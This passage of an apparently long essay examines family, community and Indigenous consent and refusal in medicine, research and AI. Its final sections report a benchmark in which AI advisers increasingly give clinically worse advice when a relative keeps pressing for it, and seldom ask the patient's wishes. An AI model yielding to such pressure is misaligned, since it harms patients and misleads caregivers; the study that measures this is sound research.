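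Mrs Kim had experienced this arrangement before. Her children had once agreed to an operation for her without telling her that she had cancer, and they kept the diagnosis from her for about two years. Looking back, she thought they had done a good thing. If survey researchers had asked her only which treatment she wanted, her answer would have suggested that her family was about to overrule her, but if they had asked only who should decide, they would have missed her wish for a quick death.

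Other studies suggest that people commonly want different things for themselves and for those they love. In *Factors underlying surrogate medical decision-making in middle eastern and east Asian women*, Hammami, Al Balkhi and colleagues (2020) asked 240 women in Riyadh to rank 28 considerations, once as an imagined patient and once as the relative deciding for a patient. The women gave more weight to the burden on their families when they answered as patients, and more to the fear of losing someone when they answered as relatives. In a 2008 Japanese survey cited in *Can physicians' judgments of futility be accepted by patients?*, members of the public wanted life-prolonging treatment more for relatives than for themselves.

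All these people were imagining a situation, and the women in Riyadh were mostly healthy, with an average age of 33. But if the pattern holds when patients are actually ill, a loving family that decides for a patient will often choose more treatment than she would have chosen, even if they all share the same values.

The wording of a question or category can also mislead. Khaleghparast, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, pooled four studies and estimated that 54% of patients preferred a surrogate to decide, with a margin of error from 17% to 90%. The estimate appears to include patients who had only named a surrogate. Naming a daughter to speak for you if you fall into a coma is different from asking her to make decisions for you while you are awake.

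### Handing over a decision and being overruled

Zhao, Birchley and Huxtable (2025), in *Translation of bioethics across cultural borders*, interviewed 35 doctors, nurses, social workers and volunteers who provide palliative care in eastern China. A geriatrician told them about a 97-year-old man who had recovered from a lung infection. The man said he did not want intensive care or a breathing tube if his breathing failed badly again and the doctors thought he was unlikely to recover. About a month later his condition worsened. His daughter was distraught, and his son insisted on doing everything possible. Doctors put in the tube, took it out, put it back and finally cut an opening in his windpipe. He died soon afterwards, and the geriatrician thought he had probably died in great pain.

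In both this case and Mrs Kim's, children asked for treatment that their parent would not have chosen. Mrs Kim had given her children the decision, but as far as the geriatrician's account goes, this patient had not. Delegation means that a patient knowingly lets relatives decide, even if she expects them to choose something she would not. In an override, relatives prevail over a choice that the patient has made and not given up. So a mismatch between the treatment and the patient's preference doesn't show whether the patient delegated the decision or was overridden.

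Alfahmi makes the same distinction for Saudi hospitals, using a classification by Gómez-Vírseda and colleagues. It is family paternalism when the family takes full control without anyone checking what a competent patient prefers, and delegation when the patient prefers the family to take the lead. Alfahmi thinks doctors should ask every patient what they prefer, and keep asking as the illness changes.

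The answer may still be hard to interpret. A woman may "delegate" because she believes her male relatives will insist on their choice anyway, or because she fears violence if she upsets them. Alfahmi adds that elderly patients' true wishes are hard to assess when relatives surround them, which is a good reason to ask in private.

Some patients can neither hand a decision to their families nor object to the one their families make, because they do not know there is a decision. *Justification for requiring disclosure of diagnoses and prognoses to dying patients* recounts the death of an elderly woman with bowel cancer in a Saudi hospital. Her sons and daughters had told her she had a treatable infection and would go home in a few days, and had insisted that the staff not tell her the truth. The practice is not unusual in the region. *From Diagnosis to Disclosure* describes a series of cases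 of inherited prostate cancer in Oman. In five of them, children or spouses withheld some or all of the information from the patient to protect him from distress.

In the cancer family, the elder son could type "we have decided on chemotherapy" into his AI adviser whether his mother asked him to choose, refused the treatment and lost the argument, or thinks she is going in for tests.

### What the staff could see

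Chinese practice is less uniform than the 97-year-old's death suggests. Every professional Zhao and colleagues interviewed tended to some degree to put the family's decision first, even those who called patient autonomy a golden rule of palliative care. But one oncologist refused to admit patients whose families wanted to hide the truth until the end. A nurse described holding family meetings when patient and relatives disagreed. If the family still disagreed afterwards, staff asked the patient whether he wanted to change his authorisation letter and appoint someone else. This safeguard lets the patient take the decision back. In general, though, Zhao and colleagues found that staff followed a patient's wishes only once the family had agreed to them.

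Interviews like these are good evidence that overrides happen and of how staff justify them, but not of how often they happen, because the researchers recruited from established palliative teams and through those teams' contacts. Staff are also more likely to remember conflicts that troubled them than patients who were content to let a daughter decide everything. We also can no longer ask the man of 97 whether he would have let his son's wishes prevail, as Mrs Kim would have done.

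Few studies have measured who actually decides. *The use of palliative care by people of Islamic faith*, a review of research on Muslim patients, found only four that did, and their results differed on whether doctors or families usually made the decision.

Even when a relative signs, the decision may in effect be the doctor's. In *Surrogate Decision-Making by Family Caregivers for Hyperthermic Intraperitoneal Chemotherapy in Gastric Cancer*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 relatives in Guangxi, in southern China. Each had agreed to heated chemotherapy for a patient who was in no state to decide. Doctors wash the heated drugs through the abdomen around the time of stomach surgery. Nine relatives said they had essentially done what the doctor recommended. The other six weighed the doctor's advice against what they had learned elsewhere, including online. All 15 patients received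 the treatment, so the study did not include relatives who refused it.

### When neither the patient nor the family prevails

Asagumo (2021), in *Relational Autonomy, the Right to Reject Treatment, and Advance Directives in Japan*, describes a case in which a hospital overruled both the patient and his family. The case resembles one Asagumo saw as a junior doctor, with the details changed. Mr Yamada, an 83-year-old with moderate dementia, had written years earlier that he distrusted hospitals and did not want his life prolonged. A few days before his collapse, he had again refused any intervention. When he fell gravely ill, his wife panicked and called an ambulance, and the family frantically persuaded him to accept treatment. He nodded, then lost consciousness and was not awake for anything that followed. His wife soon regretted her decision and asked the doctors to stop treatment, knowing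 that he would die.

The hospital's ethics committee refused. It argued that his note was more than ten years old and named no particular illness, and that the nod was the latest expression of his wishes. It also said the law was ambiguous. Japanese doctors have reason to be cautious, since two were nearly prosecuted for murder in 2008 after removing ventilators from seven dying patients at the families' request.

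Asagumo thinks relational autonomy would have helped Mr Yamada. His wife and son had known him for decades and could confirm that his views had not changed. In this role, relatives are witnesses to what the patient wants, and they can strengthen his refusal without gaining authority to override it. The 97-year-old's children might have done the same for him.

### How the law ranks relatives

Article 1219 of China's Civil Code requires doctors to explain surgery and other special treatment to the patient and obtain consent. If explaining it to the patient is impossible or inappropriate, they must explain it to close relatives and obtain their consent instead. Li and Iong (2026), in *Who defines good and bad?*, read this exception as applying when a patient cannot express a will. Zhao and colleagues think it also covers competent patients if the staff see fit. The word "inappropriate" allows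 the second reading, because a doctor might consider it inappropriate to tell a lucid woman that she is dying.

On either reading, the article lets relatives consent in the patient's place, which is different from letting them block what she has chosen. In practice, that difference can disappear. A nurse told Zhao and colleagues that her team needs the surrogate's permission for any invasive treatment, even if the patient is mentally capable. Li and Iong add that doctors often ask relatives to sign the patient's forms, and that official guidance has no clear rule for conflicts between patient and family. Adult children also face social pressure, because others may see them as unfilial if they choose palliative care for a parent.

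American laws on default surrogates apply only after a patient has lost capacity and if she has not appointed anyone. The Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act of 1993, a model law for the states, puts the spouse first, followed by adult children, parents, and siblings. If people of the same rank disagree, the doctor follows the majority of those who have given their views. A tie disqualifies everyone of that rank or below.

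Under these rules, the husband in the cancer family would decide alone if his wife lost capacity. If he had died, the two sons could outvote their sister. But the Act requires them to follow their mother's instructions and other known wishes, and to consider her best interests only where these don't settle the question. This is a version of substituted judgment, the rule that a surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen, and it depends on the sons knowing what that is.

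Saudi rules have sometimes given a husband a veto even when his wife is competent. Alfahmi reports that the professional code of the Saudi Commission for Health Specialties requires a husband's written consent to any procedure that may affect his wife's fertility, but does not require hers when he is sterilised. In one case, a woman in her fifties who could no longer have children needed a hysterectomy for pain and bleeding, and her own consent was not enough. Under the health ministry's 2019 guidelines, however, the patient's consent is sufficient if there is a clinical need for the treatment, and the spouse need only be informed. The husband can then object, and perhaps get an answer, but he can't stop the operation.

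A family can also get its way by taking the patient elsewhere. Saudi Arabia permits orders not to resuscitate a dying patient, but according to Alfahmi, an order applies only in the hospital that holds it. Relatives who disagree with an order, even one the patient made herself, may move her to another hospital, where staff could resuscitate her. Leaving is usually the mildest way to object, but relatives who take the patient with them in effect veto her decision.

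### The family veto in organ donation

Relatives perhaps have the most power over a person's recorded decision after that person dies. Cignarella and colleagues, cited by Alfahmi, report that Australian policy lets families override a person's consent to donate organs. In Saudi Arabia, a senior member of the extended family may veto a donation even if the dead person's parents have no objection.

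Two sets of figures on organ donation don't show how often families overrule people who had registered their consent, because neither counts those people separately. The Saudi Centre for Organ Transplantation reports that families refuse in 62% of cases, but not how many of the potential donors had agreed to donate while alive. In the records of three Australian hospitals from 2012 to 2016, 65% of families agreed to donation. Alfahmi reports that families declined in 11% of cases and that the patients themselves had already refused in 5%.

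Some refusals may not override the person's wishes. In interviews that Alfahmi cites, relatives of potential donors mostly wanted to spare the dying person further suffering and keep the body whole. Many also said that the person had hinted at not wanting to be cut open. Those relatives may have been witnesses, like Mr Yamada's wife, and their testimony could be more recent than a box ticked on a form years before.

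Alfahmi thinks a donor's consent should stand whatever the family says. Unlike the 97-year-old's son, the donor's relatives can argue that the dead person can no longer suffer from the decision, while they will have to live with it. But the decision also affects patients waiting for a transplant, who have no say in it.

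## Can a community consent or refuse for its members?

Unlike relatives who overrule a patient, a chief or council may decide for thousands of people without having met most of them. Researchers who run medical trials in rural Africa have had to work out how much such leaders can decide on villagers' behalf, because in many places researchers must speak to the chief before they can approach a villager.

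### Permission first, then consent

Researchers usually seek community permission first, meaning approval by the community's leaders or assembly, and then ask each person for informed consent. *Engaging diverse communities participating in clinical trials* (Nyika, Chilengi and colleagues, 2010) describes how this worked in malaria vaccine trials in Burkina Faso, Mali, Gabon and Tanzania.

In Balonghin, a village in Burkina Faso, senior researchers met the chief and his elders before holding smaller meetings with villagers. The chief eventually gave permission at a ceremony with food and traditional dances. In Mali, the team had to inform officials from the health ministry down to the mayor before it could make an appointment with the chief. To the researchers' surprise, women spoke freely at the meeting that followed. In Korogwe, Tanzania, parents took an information sheet home to discuss,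 and fieldworkers then went to answer questions at every household with a child of the right age.

The leaders and researchers explained that permission to enter a village did not replace anyone's own consent. Nyika and colleagues reject the term "community consent" because it might suggest otherwise. Article 6 of UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights*, which member states adopted in October 2005, allows researchers to seek the additional agreement of a community's legal representatives, but never allows that agreement or a leader's consent to replace the individual's.

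A chief can therefore keep a trial out of the village, but he cannot enrol anyone in it. If he refuses, a woman who wanted to join cannot. If he agrees, researchers may ask her, and she may still refuse.

Even that much power needs a justification. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body that Nyika and colleagues quote, warned that recruiting individuals without their leaders' assent may be disrespectful and may damage relationships within the community. Another reason is practical, because people who feel left out can sometimes stop research without a formal veto. Pressure from activists and the media ended trials of the HIV drug tenofovir in Cambodia, Cameroon and Thailand, even though the researchers had worked with ethics committees. In Cambodia and Thailand, one complaint was that nobody had involved the community.

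Nyika and colleagues worked for the malaria trials' sponsor or at the research sites, and in every example they give, the chief agreed. Readers can learn a good deal from their account about how leaders grant permission, but little about how easily leaders can withhold it. In Balonghin, the researchers had worked in the community for at least eight years and had contributed substantially to its health care, so a chief might well hesitate to turn them away.

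### Where the two steps run together

People who live under this system disagree about whose consent it requires. For *Perceptions of consent, permission structures and approaches to the community*, Kengne-Ouafo, Nji and colleagues (2014) spoke to 179 people in north-west Cameroon before a genetic study of podoconiosis, a swelling of the legs that affects people who farm barefoot on volcanic soil. Participants said permission passed from the *fon*, the traditional ruler, to the head of each quarter of the village, and then to the heads of families. Many thought the family head should consent for everyone in his compound, because he would have to answer for anything that went wrong.

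Several women agreed. Others said that the father was not always right, that they could persuade him, or that if his decision was unsatisfactory, "you can decide yourself whether to participate or not". People under 25 mostly wanted to decide for themselves. The study may understate this disagreement, because only 70 of the participants were women and the fieldwork took place during the busiest part of the farming season, when women found it hardest to get away.

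One health worker said that about 97% of people took part if he went through the traditional council first. A figure that high could mean that people trust the council's judgement, or that few feel able to refuse once it has decided.

In *Gurus and Griots*, Appiah (2021) describes how a chief's permission for a study can become an instruction to join it. He had helped to run a mental health programme for 1,572 adults in 165 rural communities in Ghana. After a chief approves a study, he commonly has the town crier announce it and ask residents to take part. Appiah considers this coercive, even if nobody intends it to be, and advises researchers to politely decline a chief's offer of such an announcement. Nyika and colleagues have a similar worry about peer pressure, since a villager who refuses may seem to oppose the whole community.

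The same thing can happen inside a household. Among some peoples of Ghana's Upper East region, the head of the household says he must sleep on the matter and consult the ancestors. He may then approve the study and nominate the members who will take part, which goes beyond letting the researchers in. To recruit a married woman, the researchers also need her husband's permission. This gives him the kind of veto that Dove and colleagues refused to give the partners of pregnant women.

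Appiah thinks these customs undermine individual choice, but also that they protect people from exploitation and that researchers have no right to go around them. Both claims can be true, because a chief with enough authority to send a dishonest researcher away can also make it hard for community members to refuse an honest one.

*Balancing Ethics and Culture* (Appiah, Raviola and Weobong, 2024) reviewed 35 publications on research in Africa and found the same conflict between individual consent and the authority of gatekeepers, the people whose approval an outsider needs to reach others. These publications recommend a consent process with several steps, a model of consent developed in Africa, and a "rapid ethical assessment" before recruitment, like the interviews in Cameroon. In a randomised trial in Ethiopia, people understood the consent process better where researchers had made such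 an assessment first. But a villager can understand that she is free to refuse and still not dare to do so after the town crier's visit.

### Which communities can give permission?

Weijer and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed fitting research protections to different types of community. Under their scheme, a community can give or refuse consent as a body only if it has a legitimate political authority, meaning one entitled to make decisions that bind its members. A town or a tribe with its own government may qualify. People who share an illness or an ancestry usually have no such authority, although they may have organisations that researchers can consult. Depending on the community, researchers may need to consult it and get its consent, only consult it, or provide just the ordinary protections for individuals.

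By this test, the rural district's council could give or refuse permission for the AI triage tool, but the district's diabetic residents could not do so as a group. A patients' association could still speak to the council on their behalf.

Weijer and Emanuel's scheme adds a community's consent to the individual's, as UNESCO's rule does. This limits the harm if leaders wrongly consent, because each person can still refuse. In some projects, though, individuals can't refuse separately.

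### When nobody can opt out alone

In 2016, Florida residents put up "no consent" signs on their lawns to protest a planned release of genetically modified mosquitoes, which a homeowner cannot keep off her property the way she can a researcher.

The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on such trials in 2014. Singh (2019) explains in *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research* that the guidance calls for up to three levels of authorisation: consent from individuals where relevant, agreement from the community, and permission from the government. Under the guidance, someone is a research participant if researchers intervene on her directly, deliberately manipulate her environment, interact with her to collect data, or obtain identifiable private information about her. The WHO concluded that people who merely live near a release site meet none of these conditions,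 so researchers do not need their individual consent. Researchers do need consent from anyone whose blood they test.

That conclusion is open to question, because releasing modified mosquitoes in a neighbourhood looks very much like manipulating its residents' environment. Singh describes a malaria trial in Pakistan in which residents counted as research subjects because researchers manipulated their environment by spraying insecticide in their living quarters.

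Researchers have more experience with mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them less likely to pass on dengue. These mosquitoes are not genetically modified, but they raise much the same problem of consent. In Cairns, Australia, a team spent two years on community engagement and then asked every household in the release areas for written consent. About 97% agreed. If a household refused, the team did not release mosquitoes there or on the properties next door. Singh reports that refusals sometimes caused tensions.

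Elsewhere, teams sought consent differently. In Yogyakarta, Indonesia, researchers released mosquitoes in public places near people's homes after getting the community's support, and asked individual residents for permission only before using their property. On Tri Nguyen Island in Vietnam, researchers asked a representative of every household, and more than 95% agreed. Under all of these procedures, someone who refused could still encounter the mosquitoes, which fly and pass *Wolbachia* on to their offspring.

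In the Pakistani trial, village elders gave permission for a study of nine sectors, each with about 2,000 people. Researchers sprayed some sectors and left others unsprayed for comparison. Singh suggests that elders' permission may be an acceptable substitute for individual consent in trials where asking everyone would make the research unworkable. UNESCO's declaration does not allow this substitution. The trial also supports Singh's suggestion less than it seems to, because a team that has to enter houses to spray bedrooms could presumably ask the residents for consent.

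International research guidelines offer a better route by letting an ethics committee waive individual consent if the study would not be feasible without the waiver, has important social value and poses no more than minimal risk. The elders may still have to agree, but their agreement doesn't have to be treated as consent for anyone else.

Gene drives make it harder to say which community should be asked. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population. If modified mosquitoes travel, one village's permission may decide the matter for the next village or country. Singh sensibly wants extensive local engagement before any trial, but a village cannot give permission for people who live outside it.

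### When research harms the group

Research can also harm people who never took part in it. Starting in 1990, Arizona State University researchers collected blood from members of the Havasupai, a small Native American tribe in the Grand Canyon. The donors understood that the project was about diabetes, which was common in the tribe, although the consent form referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration.

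The migration research implied that the tribe's ancestors had come from Asia, contradicting its own account of its origins in the canyon. Findings about inbreeding and schizophrenia could stigmatise every Havasupai, including those who had given no blood. The tribe barred the university's researchers from its land and sued. In 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and to return the remaining samples. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the broad consent form had been enough.

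Better consent forms would have helped the donors, but no form signed by an individual can protect a group from conclusions about it. If one member had refused, a cousin's blood would have supported the same findings. Removing names from the samples would not have protected the group either. Nyika and colleagues give another example. Studies found that certain mutations linked to breast and colorectal cancer were more common among Ashkenazi Jews, and Jewish people became concerned about stigma. Unlike the Havasupai, Ashkenazi Jews have no government that could have refused the research for all of them.

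The Havasupai tribe's strongest claim was over its members' blood and the purpose for which they had given it. A group can enforce such a claim by controlling access to samples and records, and several Indigenous peoples have since developed rules for doing so. It doesn't follow that a group may veto any finding it dislikes. Researchers could have studied ancient migration using samples from other peoples, and the results would have implied much the same about the Havasupai.

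### Refusing as a people

The broadest of these rules is free, prior and informed consent. Under the 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, an Indigenous people should be able to decide on a project through its own representative institutions, without pressure, before the project begins, and knowing what it involves. The rule is stronger in some cases than in others. States may not relocate an Indigenous people without its consent, which amounts to a veto. Before they approve a mine on its land, they must consult it in good faith "in order to obtain" consent, but governments and Indigenous peoples disagree about whether a state may go ahead if the people refuses.

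According to *Decolonisation and Self-Regulation as Alternative Paths to Data Science Health Research Governance* (Maduka, Akintola and colleagues, 2025), geneticists have long been interested in the San of southern Africa because of their very old ancestry, and San leaders were often unhappy with the research and its conclusions. In 2017 the San issued the San Code of Research Ethics, the first of its kind in Africa. It requires researchers to show fairness, respect, care and honesty, and to obtain the community's approval through a process the San have set up. Without that approval, a study may be unable to start even if individual San people are willing to give samples.

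Other principles deal with data that already exist. In Canada, First Nations use OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Under OCAP, a First Nation collectively owns information about its members, controls how others use it, has access to it wherever it is held, and ideally holds it itself. Possession gives a community much of its control, because a community that holds the only copy can prevent a new use without winning a lawsuit. If the Havasupai had held their own samples, researchers would have had to ask them again before the later studies.

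The CARE principles for Indigenous data cover collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under them, a people could refuse a project that protects everyone's privacy but does nothing for the community. This right to refuse belongs to the group and does not replace individual consent.

### Indigenous data sovereignty and AI

Indigenous data sovereignty is the authority of Indigenous peoples to control data about their communities, lands and resources, from collection through every later use. AI has made this authority more important, because developers can reuse old records and recordings for purposes nobody had in mind when they were made. Margaret Yun-Pu Tu, an Indigenous scholar from Taiwan writing in Policy Options, wants governments to build OCAP (the First Nations principles of ownership, control, access and possession) into national AI policy. As an example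 of a community consenting on its own terms, she describes how Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation, worked with the chipmaker Nvidia on a Māori speech recognition model that was more than 90% accurate.

Carlson and Worrell's *Relational Futures* (2026), an Indigenous-led study from Australia, asked Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people how they see AI. It combined an online survey of 36 people with yarning circles, an Indigenous form of group conversation, with 22 people. The initial findings can show what kinds of concern people have, but the study is too small to show how common each one is.

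According to Elliott Bledsoe's summary of the report, *Been briefed* (2026), the participants used AI a good deal but had mixed confidence in it, and they saw possible benefits for access to services and for reviving languages. Yet many were willing to refuse it, as Carlson and Worrell (2026) explain in *‘No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility’*. They worried that automation makes decisions harder to see and to question, especially in welfare, health and social services. Australians had recently experienced this in Robodebt, a government scheme that used automated calculations to demand repayment of welfare benefits, often wrongly.

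The researchers also showed participants a picture of an imaginary "AI Elder" that might advise people on culture or help them reconnect with it. Participants asked who it would speak for and answer to. Elders have authority because of their relationships and responsibilities within a community, and software has neither. One participant wrote that "cultural authority must always sit with mob, not technology". "Mob" is an Aboriginal English word for one's own people.

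A person who can refuse to consult an AI Elder still cannot refuse the software that a welfare office uses to assess her claim. This helps to explain why the Macquarie University report recommends formal decision-making roles for Indigenous people and community governance of data, as well as stronger regulation. A September 2026 article in the UN magazine *UN Chronicle* also calls for free, prior and informed consent throughout the design, use and revision of AI systems, and raises the question of who has "the power to say no". The article gives its authors' views, not official UN policy. Neither publication settles how a community would use that power once a system was running.

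Maduka and colleagues examined research governance in Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana, Uganda and South Africa, and suggest that community-level consent may be more workable than individual consent when AI researchers analyse millions of records. One of their reasons is that the harms can be collective, for instance if an analysis stigmatises an ethnic group, and that is a good reason to ask the community. Their other reason is that contacting every patient is impractical, but this only shows that researchers may need a waiver, not that a chief can consent for the patients. If a chief could, a company could avoid asking a million people by finding one leader willing to sign.

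### What the rural district may refuse

The company that wants to build the triage tool needs the district to share residents' records and to have the clinic use the tool on every patient. Sharing the records raises much the same problem as the use of the Havasupai's blood, while using the tool on every patient is closer to releasing mosquitoes.

| Part of the plan | What the council may refuse | What a resident may still refuse |
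|---|---|---|
| Building the tool from health records | Any transfer of records, or any use of them beyond triage | The use of her own record |
| Ranking patients at the clinic | Use of the tool | Ranking by the tool, if a nurse can assess her instead |
| Interviews and surveys during a trial | The research team's access to the clinic | Taking part |
| Publishing findings about the district | Publication, if the contract says so | Publication of anything that identifies her |

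The district is not an Indigenous people, so it cannot claim a right to free, prior and informed consent. Its council has authority because residents elected it and it runs the clinic. That is enough for it to keep the tool out, even if some residents want it. The council could also accept the tool on conditions borrowed from OCAP, such as keeping the records on the clinic's computers and requiring a new vote before the company uses them for another product.

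The council's agreement does not count as consent from any individual. Under the WHO's test for research participants, a company that obtains identifiable records for research should ask the people in those records for consent, unless an ethics committee waives the requirement. If the clinic removes the names first, those people may no longer count as participants. The tool could still learn from the records to underrate diabetic patients, so the council's power to refuse matters most when individuals can no longer refuse for themselves.

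Refusing on one's own also has limits once the tool is in use. A woman who asks a nurse to assess her avoids the tool's mistakes about her own case, but she still joins the same queue, and if the tool has wrongly put three people ahead of her, she will wait longer. If many diabetic residents withdraw their records, the tool will have less information about diabetes, and those patients may get worse rankings. They would do better to ask the council together to insist on separate tests of the tool's accuracy for diabetic patients.

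The right to a nurse's assessment is still worth having, because the majority cannot take it away from residents who were outvoted. It is easy to provide as long as few people use it. If half the district does, the clinic will be running two triage systems, and the council should probably ask whether the district had really agreed.

### Who speaks for a community?

All this depends on the council or chief being entitled to speak for the community, which is often the weakest part of the case for collective refusal. Leaders may be mostly older men, gain from a project, or not understand it. Kengne-Ouafo and colleagues warn against assuming that a chief is able to appraise a research proposal. Maduka and colleagues, who are sympathetic to communal decision-making, acknowledge that deferring to male heads of household in north-western Nigeria may marginalise women and young people.

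One reply is that members may choose to defer. Maduka and colleagues ask whether people who trust a ruler to decide for them have exercised their autonomy by doing so. This is plausible for an individual. Mrs Kim in Los Angeles similarly chose to leave decisions about her treatment to her children, knowing what she was doing. But her choice covered only her own treatment, and a majority that trusts the king cannot defer to him on behalf of neighbours who don't.

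A more practical reply is to involve people besides the leader. Researchers in Ghana followed a chief's approval with public gatherings (durbars) so that younger people could speak. In Uganda, the advisory boards for HIV vaccine trials included young people and people living with HIV as well as local leaders. Kenyan researchers discussed a study of children affected by HIV at public assemblies, then asked each child's caregiver for consent in private. Asking in private matters as much as holding the assembly because it lets caregivers refuse without their neighbours watching.

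These arrangements make it harder for a leader to ignore people, but most of the boards can only advise. Researchers often set up the boards and may prefer members who are easy to work with. Singh describes a proposal for a separate ethics advisory group of outside experts to supplement community boards in gene drive research. Such a group could spot a bad study, but it would have no more right than the researchers to speak for the village.

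Defenders of collective refusal can also point out that without it, residents seldom get to decide individually. If the district's council has no say over the triage tool, the company and the clinic's managers will decide whether to use it. Even an imperfect council is better placed than they are to refuse on residents' behalf, as long as residents can vote it out.

The council runs the clinic, so it may decide not to use the tool on the seasonal farm workers. But they cannot vote the council out, so its approval is poor evidence that they accept being ranked. Before it votes, the council should ask them directly, in their own languages and without their employers present. Even then, different workers may come next season, and they will not have been asked.

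## Whose wishes do today's AI systems follow when several people are involved?

An AI adviser usually has to work from what one person types, whereas a council can send someone to ask seasonal workers what they think of a triage tool. In the cancer family, the elder son might write that "we" prefer full chemotherapy, even though his mother told him that day that she wants to go home. The adviser's response depends partly on its developer's rules and partly on how closely the model follows them.

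### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes its rules as the Model Spec. It announced the current version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026. This version organises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks people mainly by their relation to the product. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, written before the revision, explains the "chain of command" behind this ranking. Each instruction has an authority level, and if two conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority.

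Such a ranking works well if a hospital has built the adviser and forbidden it to suggest drug doses, and the son asks for a dose. It is less useful if his mother takes the phone and contradicts him, because they are both users.

Newsroom America describes "care" as including attention to the circumstances of those affected, which covers people who never type anything to the AI. The mother's interests should therefore carry some weight even if only her son uses the adviser. But a model can take her circumstances into account without anyone asking her opinion, so care does not give her standing to object.

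The revised Spec also covers what a model should do with what it learned in earlier conversations. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants, and the message should not mention the pregnancy she confided in another chat. Hardly anyone would disagree with that, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. In the difficult case of the cancer family, the son uploaded the scan reports, but they are about his mother, so it is unclear whose permission the adviser would need before summarising them for his sister.

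Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends its model, Claude, to have. Anthropic uses it in training, but a model may not behave as its developer intends. OpenAI admits that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*), so researchers have to test models to find out whose wishes they follow.

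### When a relative does the typing

*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested medical advice given to someone other than the patient. Its benchmark, CareDistance, has 450 cases, with equal numbers about older people, children and animals. In the cases about older people, the user is the patient's adult child.

The researchers started from clinical guidelines and professional reference works. A language model turned selected passages into cases, each with a description of a patient, a question about care, the answer the source supports, and a clinically worse alternative. A further check removed cases where the source did not clearly favour one answer. One case concerns a baby who spits up milk and does not need acid-suppressing medicine.

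Another model then played the caregiver in 13 versions of each case. In the neutral version, the caregiver asked what to do and followed up on the answer without stating a preference. In a second version, the caregiver kept asking for the worse option, and in a third, for the recommended one. In the other ten, the caregiver behaved in one of five ways, such as stressing practical difficulties or expressing fear and guilt, with or without asking for the worse option. The medical facts stayed the same throughout. Each conversation ran for up to five exchanges, and a judge model looked for the first answer that would give the patient inappropriate care.

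Mishra and colleagues counted only cases in which a model's first answer to the neutral question was appropriate. The last two columns show in how many of those cases the model's advice had become inappropriate by the fifth exchange.

| Model | Appropriate first answer | Went wrong when the caregiver stated no preference | Went wrong when the caregiver wanted the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 3.9% | 33.9% |
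| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.1% | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.9% | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.4% | 40.8% | 74.9% |

When caregivers kept asking for the recommended care, every model's rate stayed within three percentage points of its neutral rate, so persistence alone does not explain the last column.

Most models gave good advice at first, even when caregivers wanted something worse. Claude Sonnet 5 went wrong in 7.1% of cases on the first answer, 42.0% by the second and 70.2% by the fifth. Caregivers who keep arguing may therefore get worse advice than those who ask once.

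The caregiver's manner made less difference, raising the rate by only two to seven points when the caregiver didn't ask for the worse option. But when caregivers asked for that option and also stressed practical difficulties, GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in 65.2% of cases. If a husband says he cannot nurse his wife at night, a good adviser would look for a plan that doesn't depend on him rather than tell him that the plan she needs is unnecessary.

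These rates may be too high. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations. In their ratings of a matched subset, a preference for the worse option raised the failure rate by 20.0 and 16.7 points, compared with 46.7 points in the automatic judge's ratings. Both methods show an increase, but its true size could be less than half of the automatic judge's estimate.

Mishra and colleagues also tested whether it matters who wants the worse option. They took 112 cases in which an older patient could plausibly have sought advice herself, and ran each case twice, once with the patient as the user and once with her adult child. The failure rate rose by 35.4 percentage points when the patient said she preferred the worse option, and by 33.4 points when the child stated that preference. The difference could be due to chance, but the margin of error also allows for a gap of several points in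 either direction.

While the patient has capacity, only she may refuse the better treatment, so an adviser should not treat parent and child alike. It should make sure the patient understands the drawbacks and then help her with the plan she chooses, but it should ask her son what she wants. The benchmark counts any plan that leaves the patient clinically worse off as a failure, whoever chose it. Some of the "failures" with patients may therefore have been acceptable, though those with their children are harder to excuse.

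The models seldom asked what the patient wanted. In conversations where a caregiver pressed for the worse option, the models asked about the patient's preferences, or suggested checking them, in 12.6% of first inappropriate answers. When the advice stayed appropriate throughout, they did so in 17.5% of final answers. Mishra and colleagues counted only one answer per conversation, so a model may sometimes have asked earlier.

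For the woman with cancer, this may matter more than the clinical errors. Her oncologist has offered all four care plans, so the choice depends largely on what she values. An adviser could give her son accurate information about every plan and still help him choose the wrong one for her.

The researchers got a small improvement by adding an instruction to put appropriate care for the patient first while acknowledging the caregiver's preferences. Among caregivers who wanted the worse option and had one of the five manners, this cut Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate from 56.7% to 42.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 40.1% to 32.4%. It barely changed the rate for Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model. The researchers tested the instruction only on children's cases. It concerns the patient's medical interests, so an instruction for the cancer family's adviser would also have to mention the mother's wishes.

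### One assistant for several people

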